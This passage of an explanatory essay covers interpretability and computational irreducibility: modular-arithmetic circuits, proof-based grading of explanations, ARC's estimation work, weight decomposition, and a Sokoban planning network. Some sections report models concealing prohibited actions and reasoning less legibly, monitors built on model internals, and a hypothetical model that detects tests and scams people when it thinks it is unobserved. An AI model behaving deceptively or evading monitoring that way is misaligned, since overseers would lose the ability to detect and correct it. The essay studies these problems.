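The explanation also doesn't carry over automatically to other networks trained on the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named the rotation method the "Clock" and showed that some transformers learn a different one, the "Pizza". Both methods start by placing the numbers on circles. The Pizza method then takes the midpoint of the two points. The midpoint's angle from the centre is either half the combined angle or exactly opposite that, and doubling it gives the combined angle in both cases. If the two points are nearly opposite each other,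 the midpoint is too close to the centre to give a clear direction, so the network needs another frequency for those pairs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues also found that one network can contain several algorithms in parallel.

Some regularities hold across networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that an image-generating network trained to add numbers shown as pictures also groks the task and combines periodic features using trigonometric identities. Someone who has explained one such network knows what to look for in the next, but still has to check that it is there.

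### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

An explanation may sound convincing without being accurate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, tests explanations of one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers by turning the explanations into proofs. A program called a verifier takes each network's weights and an explanation, and returns a percentage of inputs that the network is guaranteed to get right.

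A good proof is short, meaning that the verifier has little to compute, and tight, meaning that the guaranteed accuracy is close to the true one. Either is easy to achieve alone. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy and takes no understanding, but four numbers between 0 and 63 already allow 16.8 million inputs, and ten numbers allow about 10¹⁸. Guaranteeing an accuracy of at least 0 per cent takes no work. Understanding the network can make a proof shorter than the first and tighter than the second. For instance, if somebody can prove from the weights that only comparisons between two numbers matter, the verifier has 64² = 4,096 pairs to check, however long the list is.

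Gross and colleagues built proofs that used different amounts of understanding of a network, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs. The tightness of a proof's bound also indicated how faithful the explanation behind it was to the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see this as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, whichever method produced it.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. A trained network's weights never match the tidy algorithm exactly, and the differences follow no pattern that a proof could use, so the proof has to assume the worst about them. Suppose a hundred small errors each shift a result by 0.01 up or down. If their directions are unrelated, they typically shift it by about 0.1 in total, but the worst case is 1.0, and such worst cases compound from one step of the proof to the next.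 These were also toy networks, and the proofs gave no new insight into how they work. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### Estimating behaviour without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, has made such estimates its main project. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of why they could be valuable. Suppose a network misbehaves only when three unrelated conditions hold together, each of which is met by one input in a million. The network then misbehaves on one input in 10¹⁸, and detecting this by running it would take about 10¹⁸ runs. A researcher who knows about the three conditions can estimate how often each one occurs, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

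ARC conjectures that reasoning from a network's structure can always do at least as well as running it on samples, with the same amount of computation, if the method also receives suitable information about how training produced the weights. This would imply, for instance, that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call the conjecture bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, and propose testing it on the average behaviour of cellular automata, among other things. The conjecture is compatible with Wolfram's computational irreducibility, which concerns particular outcomes rather than averages. For example, knowing that half of Rule 30's cells are black after a random start does not help to find the colour of the millionth cell in the centre column.

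Wu and colleagues studied the easiest case, untrained networks whose weights are still random. The task is to estimate one such network's average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

For a single neuron this is a textbook calculation. If x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of max(0, x) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.3989. Estimating that number to within about 0.001 by sampling takes around 340,000 draws. In deeper layers, each neuron adds up many such outputs, so its total nearly follows a bell curve again, but not exactly, and the totals of different neurons are correlated. The method therefore carries a summary of the whole distribution from layer to layer, recording each neuron's average and how each pair of neurons varies together. More detailed versions also record higher-order cumulants, which are zero for an exact bell curve and so measure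 the departure from one. The method is an approximate coarse-graining that computes each layer's summary from the previous layer's summary and the weights, without running any inputs.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used standard ones. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of their method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. At eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations, but according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the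 software.

The method's advantage was greatest for rare events. One test involved estimating the probability that an output neuron's total exceeds 3. When that probability was around one in 570,000, the method came within 30 per cent of it, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. That many runs would almost always include no such event. Safety researchers mostly want to know about rare events of this kind.

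Depth remains a problem because small errors in one layer's averages pass to the next undiminished and accumulate. In 2026 ARC and the competition site AIcrowd opened a contest to find better methods, whose first phase used networks of 32 layers with 256 neurons each. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's review of the published entries, found that the purely analytic ones fell behind. The advantage of ARC's own method with third-order cumulants over sampling fell from 46 times at four layers to 1.3 times at 32.

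The best published entries ran the network on carefully chosen inputs, with some help from theory. For example, doubling the input of these networks doubles the output, so contestants could handle the input's size exactly and only had to sample its direction. But the top-ranked entrants published nothing, so their methods may be of a different kind. Phase 2 used wider and shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, and closed on 17 October 2026, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specified.

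For deep random networks, no published method estimates the average with much less computation than a well-designed set of runs. One would expect this if longer chains of computation are harder to shorten, but it is weak evidence because the methods were only a few months old.

Trained networks are even harder than random ones because training can make a few specific departures from a bell curve important, and a method would need to identify them. In a random network, these departures are small and spread evenly, so a method can ignore most of them. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the next step is a way of updating the estimate each time training adjusts the weights. One idea is to treat the weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which would be a compressed description of the network. ARC doubts that this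 will work exactly as stated.

### A network with 432 weights

ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of very small trained networks, in January 2026 to find out how hard trained networks are to explain. Each network has between 8 and 1,408 weights and performs a simple task. ARC has spent the most effort on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. These networks are recurrent, meaning that the same neurons update their values each time a new number arrives.

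ARC considers such a network explained when someone can deduce its accuracy from the weights, and measures the explanation's completeness in bits. Each check of the weights with an unpredictable result adds bits to the total, as does any surprise that remains about the accuracy. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights.

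The smallest network that ARC analysed in the announcement has 10 weights, takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input, and is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which region the input falls in. In some regions the coefficients differ, but in a direction that never causes a mistake. In two regions they have to be equal, and training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the two numbers nearly tie. From this, one can calculate the error rate in a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights takes 14 bits, comparing coefficients takes 4, and the two near-equalities take 11 each, for a total of 40. ARC considers this network fully understood.

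The next network reads three numbers, has 32 weights and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Going through its regions one by one would already take too many bits, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the input. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and thinks it more or less understands this network too.

ARC has not managed to explain a network with 432 weights and 16 neurons, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time, though it has made progress. Two of the neurons always add up to the largest number so far (or 0 if no number has been positive). At each step, one takes the sum of both previous values, and the other takes the amount, if any, by which the new number exceeds that sum. For the list 3, 5, 4, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). Three more neurons use this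 pair to work out what the largest number would have been if one of the recent ones had been left out. ARC extended the idea to build a network by hand that has 22 such neurons and is right 99 per cent of the time.

The other 11 neurons are much more densely connected, and most of them do not correspond to anything in the handmade network. The descriptions of the first five are approximate, and ARC has no way to track how the approximation errors affect the answer. ARC set a public challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does.

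### What the small networks imply about irreducibility

ARC could not deduce from the weights why the network is right 95.3 per cent of the time and not 80 or 99, even though the weights fit on a page, the task has a one-line description, and anyone can run the network as often as they like. Wolfram had similar trouble with networks of about 100 weights, but he judged them by looking at plots, whereas ARC tried to work out the mechanism and had a numerical test of success. If a network with 432 weights cannot be explained, it is hard to be confident about explaining networks with billions of times as many.

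The network's computation is not irreducible in any useful sense. It is already short, with ten steps and about 2,900 multiplications, and it has an approximate shortcut. Finding the second-largest number directly takes at most 12 comparisons and gives the network's answer 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC's unsolved problem is to show from the weights that the network errs on 4.7 per cent of inputs.

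The obstacle may well be description length rather than running time. The exact pattern of errors could depend on accidents of training that have no description much shorter than the weights, like the structureless errors that Gross and colleagues found. Each of these details affects the accuracy a little, so a method that captures the main mechanism can still give a poor estimate. It also has to compete with simply running the network, which takes very little compute. Ten thousand runs take about 29 million multiplications, a fraction of a second on a laptop, and determine the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

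Researchers have not searched for explanations of trained networks for very long. ARC thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complicated networks, compared with partly understanding enormously complicated ones. Failing to find an explanation is weak evidence that none exists, especially after a short search.

ARC expects explanations to exist. Paul Christiano, who returned as its executive director in 2026, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain surprising regularities eventually. Machine learning is the exception so far. He can measure how often GPT-5.6 correctly answers randomly generated maths problems, but he cannot predict that rate by analysing the network. The second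 bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. If so, a search similar to the gradient descent that finds a behaviour might also find its explanation. Christiano gives this second bet less than even odds, and puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10 per cent.

Christiano's first bet is compatible with a lot of irreducibility, because he only requires an explanation to predict statistical regularities, such as a success rate, not every individual output.

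### Language models

For language models, nobody has anything like the explanation of the modular addition network, but researchers can measure how far such a model can be compressed. This gives a guarantee about its behaviour on new data. If a model can be written down in K bits and is tested on m independent examples that it was trained on, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most

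training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The reason is again a counting argument. There are few short descriptions, so it is very unlikely that any of them would fit a large amount of data by luck.

For a model the size of Kimi K3, the guarantee depends on the number of bits per weight. With ten trillion independent examples and 16 bits for each of the 2.8 trillion weights, the square root is about 1.25, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. At one bit per weight it would be about 0.31, and at a tenth of a bit about 0.10. Real text is not made of independent examples, so an actual bound needs more careful mathematics. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first bounds for pretrained language models that guaranteed anything, by restricting training so that the model takes far fewer bits to store.

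These bounds show that some language models have found regularities in text rather than just memorising it. They cover only the compressed model's average error on text like the training data. Like a zip file, the compressed model may be no easier to understand than the original.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried to find a description that is both simple and readable for a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They split the model's weights into parts that each do one small job. Most earlier methods fitted a simpler substitute to the network's internal activity, which makes it hard to tell which weights are responsible for a behaviour or what the network will do on unfamiliar text.

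A layer's weights form a table, or matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix as a sum of much simpler ones, each of which looks for a single pattern in its input and, in proportion to how strongly it finds it, adds a single pattern to the output. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, one such part takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. There may be more parts than rows or columns, because networks often store more patterns than they have neurons. A training process adjusts the parts to satisfy several demands together:

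- The parts must add up to the original weights.
- As few parts as possible should matter for any one input.
- Removing the parts that do not matter, in any combination, must leave the output nearly unchanged.

The removal requirement is the hardest to check. If 30 parts supposedly don't matter for some input, there are about a billion ways to remove some of them, and the method also allows partial removal. Earlier work tested random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination that does the most damage and train the parts to withstand it. This guards against a set of parts that reproduces the output only because their errors happen to cancel.

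The resulting model behaves similarly to the original, and its trade-off between accuracy and the number of parts in use was better than that of the earlier methods in the comparison. Many of the parts were readable. One responds to certain verb forms, such as "is", and works with another part to detect the word "it" followed by such a verb. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how parts combine to choose a gendered pronoun and to close a bracket. They also rewrote by hand the weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended.

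This is much more than anyone had done with the weights of a language model before, but it catalogues the parts and works out a few behaviours without explaining the whole model. The model is also about 40,000 times smaller than Kimi K3. The method assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any input, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it could not take apart networks without this property. The fractured skull network suggests that the assumption may hold better for some networks than others. Bushnaq and colleagues also leave open what "simple" should mean. They hold that interpretability calls for the shortest description of a network, but not which kind of description to use. Someone could measure the bits in the parts, the number of parts in use at a time or the computation each part performs, and a different choice could lead to a different set of parts.

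Some of the largest teams are meanwhile proceeding without a complete account. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has found such an account difficult to reach, but that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation into text is a coarse summary that may indicate what a model is working on at some moment, but it is not meant to show how the weights produced that activity.

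The change also has a practical reason. Until recently, people could learn a lot about a model's intermediate steps by reading its written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal prohibited actions. Investigators then need to know what a model was representing when it acted, and an approximate answer within days is more useful to them than a complete one in ten years. According to Smith and colleagues, Google DeepMind's team now picks problems it can help solve directly and judges its progress by experiment.

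## Whether goal-directed behaviour can be irreducible

The argument's third premise is that a network's pursuit of goals is among the computations that have no shortcut. This premise matters most to safety researchers, many of whom would accept being unable to predict every word a model writes if they could find out what it is trying to achieve. Peter Park argued in *The limited upside of interpretability* that they are unlikely to learn a network's goals from its internals in the time they have.

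### The analogy with ecology

Park started from a paper by Beckage and colleagues on the limits of prediction in ecology. They treat an ecosystem as a computation that updates its own state. An astronomical model can give the Earth's position millions of years from now without stepping through the years in between, but they argue that many ecosystems have no such model. Nobody can list in advance which features of a habitat will matter to a species, the species affect one another in complicated ways, and their interactions can create new situations, such as a niche that didn't exist before. Park thinks this probably applies to advanced AI agents too. An agent that sends emails, for instance, changes what people do and then has to respond to what they do next.

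Park therefore thinks data from inside the agent offer no shortcut to running it in its environment. He does not rule out coarse-graining. Beckage and colleagues point out that ecologists may be able to predict a forest's rough mix of species, even if they can't predict which tree will fill a particular gap. But an ecosystem has far fewer parts than a gas, and local interactions matter more, so averages are less reliable. Park expects coarse models of AI systems to give robust predictions about only a few things.

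Park's examples of successful coarse models include Fisher's principle, which explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many sons as daughters. If one sex becomes rarer, its members have more offspring on average, so parents who produce more of that sex have an advantage until the numbers even out. The principle predicts a precise ratio without any knowledge of genes, but Park says such cases are extremely rare. Most simple models of complex systems predict only the direction of a change, such as a rise in voter turnout during a national crisis. He therefore recommends safety measures that need little knowledge of the system, such as limiting the actions an AI can take.

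Park uses the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons upwards, as a warning for interpretability. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it within about a year, and Park says it failed because of computational irreducibility. The newspaper report he quotes gives different reasons. The project's leaders had sidelined the researchers who study thought and behaviour, and the neuroscientist Peter Dayan called a large simulation "radically premature", which leaves open that one might work later, when people know more.

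Beren, a commenter who has worked in neuroscience, suspected ordinary mismanagement and hype. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, he stressed that researchers have much better access to networks than biologists have to organisms, and he added that researchers also know the exact learning rule and all the training data. Park had already argued that better access would speed up the work only moderately, because it would not remove the irreducibility.

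### The replies to Park

A commenter called Erik agreed that nobody will predict an advanced AI's actions in detail without running it, but he compared this to AlphaZero. People can't predict its moves, he argued, yet anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. But AlphaZero drew most of its games against Stockfish and lost fewer than one in a hundred, so "it will not lose" would have been a safe prediction. Some coarse prediction is still reliable, though which one depends on the opponent.

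Erik also described how such a prediction might come from a network's internals. In his example, researchers find a computation that seems to check whether the model is still in a test environment. When they change its result, the model starts trying to scam the people in the simulation. Erik called this example unrealistically optimistic, but he saw nothing in Park's argument that rules it out.

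Another commenter, Beth, objected that the argument proves too much. If irreducible systems have no simplified model that makes useful predictions, humans are not irreducible, since we predict one another all the time from goals, habits and knowledge. Park completely agreed, and said his main point had been that it is hard to identify a person's intentions just from access to their brain.

Accepting that answer means giving up most of the third premise. If a person's goals predict much of what they do, then goal-directed behaviour has a shortcut, and the remaining difficulty is finding the goals. Adolfi and colleagues' results on circuits show that a short description can exist and still be hard to find, but that is a different obstacle from irreducibility.

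Another commenter objected that the concept of irreducibility treats the difficulty of predicting a system as a yes-or-no matter, when it varies by degree. The commenter also pointed out that Park moved between asking for predictions that are likely to hold in a new environment and predictions that are guaranteed to. No science outside fundamental physics offers guarantees, but coarse models are much more dependable in chemistry than in ecology, and it is hard to know in advance which one interpretability will resemble. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) similarly concludes, from a technical analysis, that irreducibility makes prediction impossible only if the prediction has to meet maximum standards.

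Park had two further answers, the first about design. Beren had suggested that an AI might have separate parts for its picture of the world, its planning and its values, in which case researchers could concentrate on the last two. Park agreed that this would make a system more predictable, but guessed that a system simple enough to predict would be too simple to be very capable.

Park's second answer was that people usually discover goals by watching behaviour. Evolution selects for passing on genes, but it gave animals a drive for sex, and birth control now lets people satisfy that drive without reproducing. Biologists worked this out almost entirely from what animals do, and still know little about which genes produce the drive. Park expects deceptive intentions in a network to be at least as hard to identify from its internals.

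Watching behaviour has a weakness in this case, however. As Erik pointed out, a deceptive model may behave well until it has a real chance to do otherwise, so a test works only if it fools the model. Running the agent in its exact environment would solve this, but that is seldom possible before the agent is in use. Park wrote elsewhere that an accurate simulation of the environment is probably out of reach for many uses of AI agents, though he thought the alternatives were probably even harder. In practice, then, we have to choose between running an agent in an imperfect copy of the world and reasoning from an imperfect understanding of the agent, and irreducibility does not determine which is better.

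### A goal as a short description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns" that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data in fewer bits than a full list would take, even if the description gets some of the data wrong. On his account, beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do, which is why goals are so useful for prediction.

For example, suppose an agent can move up, down, left or right on an open grid of 100 by 100 cells. Its policy can be written as a table with one move for each of the 10,000 cells. A choice among four moves takes 2 bits, so the table takes 20,000 bits. If the agent is heading for a particular cell, its policy can instead be written as that cell plus a planner, such as "move sideways to the target's column, then up or down to the target". Naming the cell takes about 14 bits, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. The planner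 takes a few lines of code and is the same for every target.

Real agents are less regular, so suppose the agent makes one of the other three moves in 5 per cent of the cells, chosen at random. Specifying which 500 of the 10,000 cells these are takes about 2,860 bits, and specifying the wrong move in each takes about 790 more.

| Description of the agent | Length | Moves it predicts |
|---|---|---|
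| A blind guess | 0 bits | 25% |
| The target and the planner | 14 bits plus the planner | 95% |
| The target, the planner and a list of exceptions | About 3,700 bits plus the planner | 100% |
| The full table | 20,000 bits | 100% |

Describing the last 5 per cent of the moves takes more than 200 times as many bits as describing the target. One would expect this if a network's goals were simple and its details were accidents of training. By contrast, if an agent's table were filled in at random, rate-distortion theory implies that even a description predicting only 95 per cent of its moves would typically need at least 16,300 bits.

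An observer who can predict 95 per cent of an agent's moves may still be unable to predict whether it will reach its target. Suppose the agent starts 25 columns and 25 rows from the target and makes the same wrong move every time it enters an exceptional cell. Once it is in the target's column, one such cell is usually enough to trap it. If it moves sideways from that cell, it moves straight back from the neighbouring one, and this repeats for ever. It arrives from fewer than one in five such starting points. If it instead has a 5 per cent chance of slipping at every step, wherever it is, it recovers from each slip and arrives after about 55 steps on average instead of 50. So an observer can predict the outcome reliably only if the agent corrects its errors, as AlphaZero does by choosing each move afresh for whatever position it is in.

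Researchers have proposed ways to measure goal-directedness. "Agents and Devices" (2018), by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, uses Bayes' rule to calculate whether a system's observed behaviour supports describing it as a device or as an agent. A device maps inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal, given its beliefs. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed scoring goal-directedness by how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it imperfectly pursues some goal than by guessing at random. A system that acts at random scores zero.

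On the grid, an observer who knows nothing about the agent has 2 bits of uncertainty about each move. Knowing the target reduces this only to about 1.2 bits, because in most cells a sideways move and a vertical move bring the agent equally close. Also knowing the planner and the 5 per cent error rate reduces it to about 0.37 bits. Even in this simple case, much of the predictive power comes from knowing how the agent pursues its goal.

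### How a goal could still be out of reach

Behaviour counts as goal-directed only if a goal helps to predict it, so calling an agent's pursuit of a goal irreducible in every respect is close to a contradiction. The route to the goal may be irreducible, as with AlphaZero's moves. There are also a few ways an observer might be unable to learn the goal itself without running the agent.

One way goal-directed behaviour could be irreducible is that the agent may have to compute for a long time before it settles on a goal. For example, a grid agent could first compute the trillionth cell of Rule 30's centre column, then head for the top-left corner if it is black and the bottom-right corner if it is white. The agent's program is only a few lines long, but computing the cell directly takes on the order of 10²⁴ updates, and nobody knows a much faster method. A person who has read every line therefore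 still can't say which corner the agent will choose.

That person does know that it will be one of the two corners, and could check in advance that both are harmless. The problem grows with the number of possible conclusions. If the agent used 13 such cells to choose among 8,192 targets, reading its program would reveal almost nothing about where it was going. Once it had chosen, however, its target would again predict its moves. Irreducible deliberation therefore delays when an observer can know the goal, but a monitor that reads the agent's conclusion can still act before the agent does. In a standard transformer, very long deliberation has to pass through the tokens it writes, which the monitor can inspect.

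An agent's goals can also come from outside it. An assistant that carries out instructions in its user's emails has a short rule for acquiring goals, but the goals are in the emails, so knowing everything about the assistant would not reveal them. This is the strongest part of Park's argument, but it does not depend on irreducibility, because the same limit applies to a very simple agent with an unknown user.

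The third possibility is that there is no single goal to find. The agent could have 100 target cells, one for each of 100 square regions of the grid, and head for the target that belongs to whichever region it is in. Describing this agent takes about 1,330 bits plus a planner, which is a fifteenth as long as the full table but almost 100 times as long as one target. An observer can easily predict each move but has to follow the agent from region to region to find out where it ends up. In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed something like this for people. Their shard theory holds that human values consist of many influences on decisions, each activated by particular contexts. If a capable network is like this, a description of its habits may be long even though no part of it is hard to compute.

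### Whether training favours compact goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives a reason to expect compact goals. It considers whether training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective of its own. The paper argues that a task with many different situations needs either a long list of responses or a short search procedure with an objective, and that a training process biased towards short descriptions will tend to produce the second. On the grid, this would favour the target and planner over the 20,000-bit table.

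The paper uses the argument as a warning, because the objective that training finds may not be the one the developers wanted. The argument is mildly encouraging for explanation, since the goal of such a network would have a short description.

Running time complicates the argument. A search procedure is short but slow, and a network can do only a fixed amount of computation in each pass. Hubinger and colleagues accept that pressure to save computing time makes learned search less likely. A forward pass with a hundred layers can't follow a long line of possible moves one step at a time, so training may store the results of searches in the weights, as habits. AlphaZero does search, but engineers wrote its search program and the network only guides it.

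There is also some direct evidence that a habit can be simpler than a goal. The mouse that Elliott and colleagues trained learned to head for the corner where the cheese often was before it learned to go to the cheese itself, and they estimated that the corner habit was the simpler policy. Simplicity bias therefore favours whichever description is shortest for the situations in training, which need not be a goal.

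Critics have also questioned whether search is the right thing to look for. Matthew Barnett argued in 2020 that an agent that only follows rules for different situations, with no internal search, can also competently do the wrong thing in a new environment. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 to the idea that a network stores its goal in a separate place. In their view, goals are a useful way to summarise behaviour and need not correspond to any component. This is compatible with Dennett's account, in which a real pattern in behaviour can exist without a matching part inside. If Belrose and Pope are right, a researcher who searches the weights for a stored objective may find nothing, even in a network whose goals are easy to state.

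### Why simplicity cannot separate a goal from a planner

The grid example assumes that the agent wants to reach the target and plans sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to establish this. They were studying how machines might learn people's preferences from their behaviour, but their result applies to any policy.

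They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Observers see only the policy. Since there is no limit on how irrational the planner can be, any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner.

A natural response is to choose the simplest compatible pair, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help:

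1. Every compatible pair contains the policy, because a short program can apply p to R and get π. So the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
2. A short program can turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair has a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs π, together with a reward of zero for everything.
3. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, together with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward.
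4. These pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest pair there is.

The second degenerate pair describes an agent that wants to do exactly what it does. Any agent counts as perfectly rational under this description, so the description explains nothing about the agent's behaviour.

A different construction reverses the goal. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p responds to its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. On the grid, (−p, −R) describes an agent that wants above all to avoid the target but plans so badly that it always walks straight to it. Adding the minus signs takes only a few bits, so a preference for simpler descriptions hardly helps to distinguish an agent's goal from its opposite.

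More observation would not settle the matter, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the entire policy and can predict every action in that environment. They also combine their result with an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does based on its guess about a person's wishes, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the assistant's regret at least half the worst possible.

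Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the "reasonable" pair for a human, the one that other people would accept, is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how biased the person is and in what way. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security number, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which choices are irrational, and even the same person can judge this differently on different occasions. The conjecture is less convincing for a simple artificial agent. The grid agent's sensible description takes perhaps a few hundred bits, so the small constants in the argument could easily make that description the shortest of all.

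The result does not affect prediction as long as nothing changes, because every compatible pair gives the same policy, but the pairs predict different behaviour when somebody replaces the planner. With a better route-finder, the grid agent will reach the target more often if it wants the target, behave as before if it wants to do what it already does, and start to succeed in avoiding the target if it wants to avoid it. A developer who makes an existing model more capable would want to know which description is right.

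People do often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions and suggest that a few of them might be enough. Researchers who study a neural network can also look at how it computes its policy. The grid agent's planner might score cells by their distance from the target and pick the lowest score, or it might only look up a move for each cell. Both mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, so finding one of them would tell researchers something they could not learn by watching the agent.

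### A network that plans

Researchers have studied the inner workings of one planning network in detail. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers expect that no fast method solves every level, so if a goal-directed task can be irreducible, Sokoban is a good candidate.

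The network follows a design Arthur Guez and colleagues published in 2019. It learned by trial and error from rewards, without being given a model of the game or a search program. It is recurrent, and for each move it runs three layers three times, or nine layers in sequence. The internal state it carries forward has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that seems to take extra time to plan. It sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more computation before it commits to a push, and training rewards this habit. If researchers show it the first position ten times before it has to move, it solves 4.7 per cent more levels. The network also has an internal plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and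 gets longer and better over the first few steps.

Earlier studies had read the plan with probes, small classifiers trained to extract a fact from a network's internal values. A probe can be misleading, because it may pick up information that the network contains but does not use. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes were unnecessary because individual channels stand for directions. If a "right" channel has a high value at some square, the network plans to push a box to the right when one reaches that square. On the board, the active squares trace the box's route to its target.

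Of the 96 channels, 20 record the movement of boxes, 10 record the movement of the player, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Another 8 mark the positions of targets, boxes or the player, and 8 hold only the next move. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover the rest of the level. This solves a scheduling problem when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over, and then the short-term channel takes it up.

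The researchers tested these labels in two ways. First, they erased the information a group of channels had stored from earlier moves, while letting the channels respond to the current position as usual. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, and doing it to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the rate by 41.3 per cent. Most of the plan therefore seems to be stored in the path channels, as they had claimed.

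In the second test, they rewrote the network's plan by changing channels according to their labels, then checked over 10,000 moves whether the network took the new action. It did so 86.3 per cent of the time for the box channels and 98.9 per cent or more for the channels that hold the next move. The rate was only 53.2 per cent for the player channels, which they attribute to these channels mattering only when the player isn't pushing a box. The best earlier probes had success rates of 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the player.

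Taufeeque and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan:

1. Some weights detect boxes, targets and the player in the picture of the board and switch on a few path squares next to them.
2. Others, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen each path by one square at a time. They work forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. The weights for going straight on are larger than the weights for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue.
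4. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels, which stop a path from growing through them.
5. The same kernels carry a negative value back along a path that has hit a dead end. This erases its last few steps and lets an alternative grow.
6. Where two paths conflict, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other.

Understanding this procedure allowed the researchers to make the network work on larger boards, which would have been difficult by trial and error. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and long paths on bigger boards tended to fade. Multiplying the plan extension kernels by 1.4 kept the paths stable, and the network solved a 40 by 40 level.

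This is a counterexample to Park's claim that an agent's internal data offer no shortcut. After the network's first few moves, an observer can read off roughly what it will do for dozens more, with far less computation than running it for each of them. The shortcut is approximate, and it depends on the board changing only through the network's own moves. The network must still work out the route before anyone can read it, and because Sokoban is hard, nobody could have written down the route without some such search.

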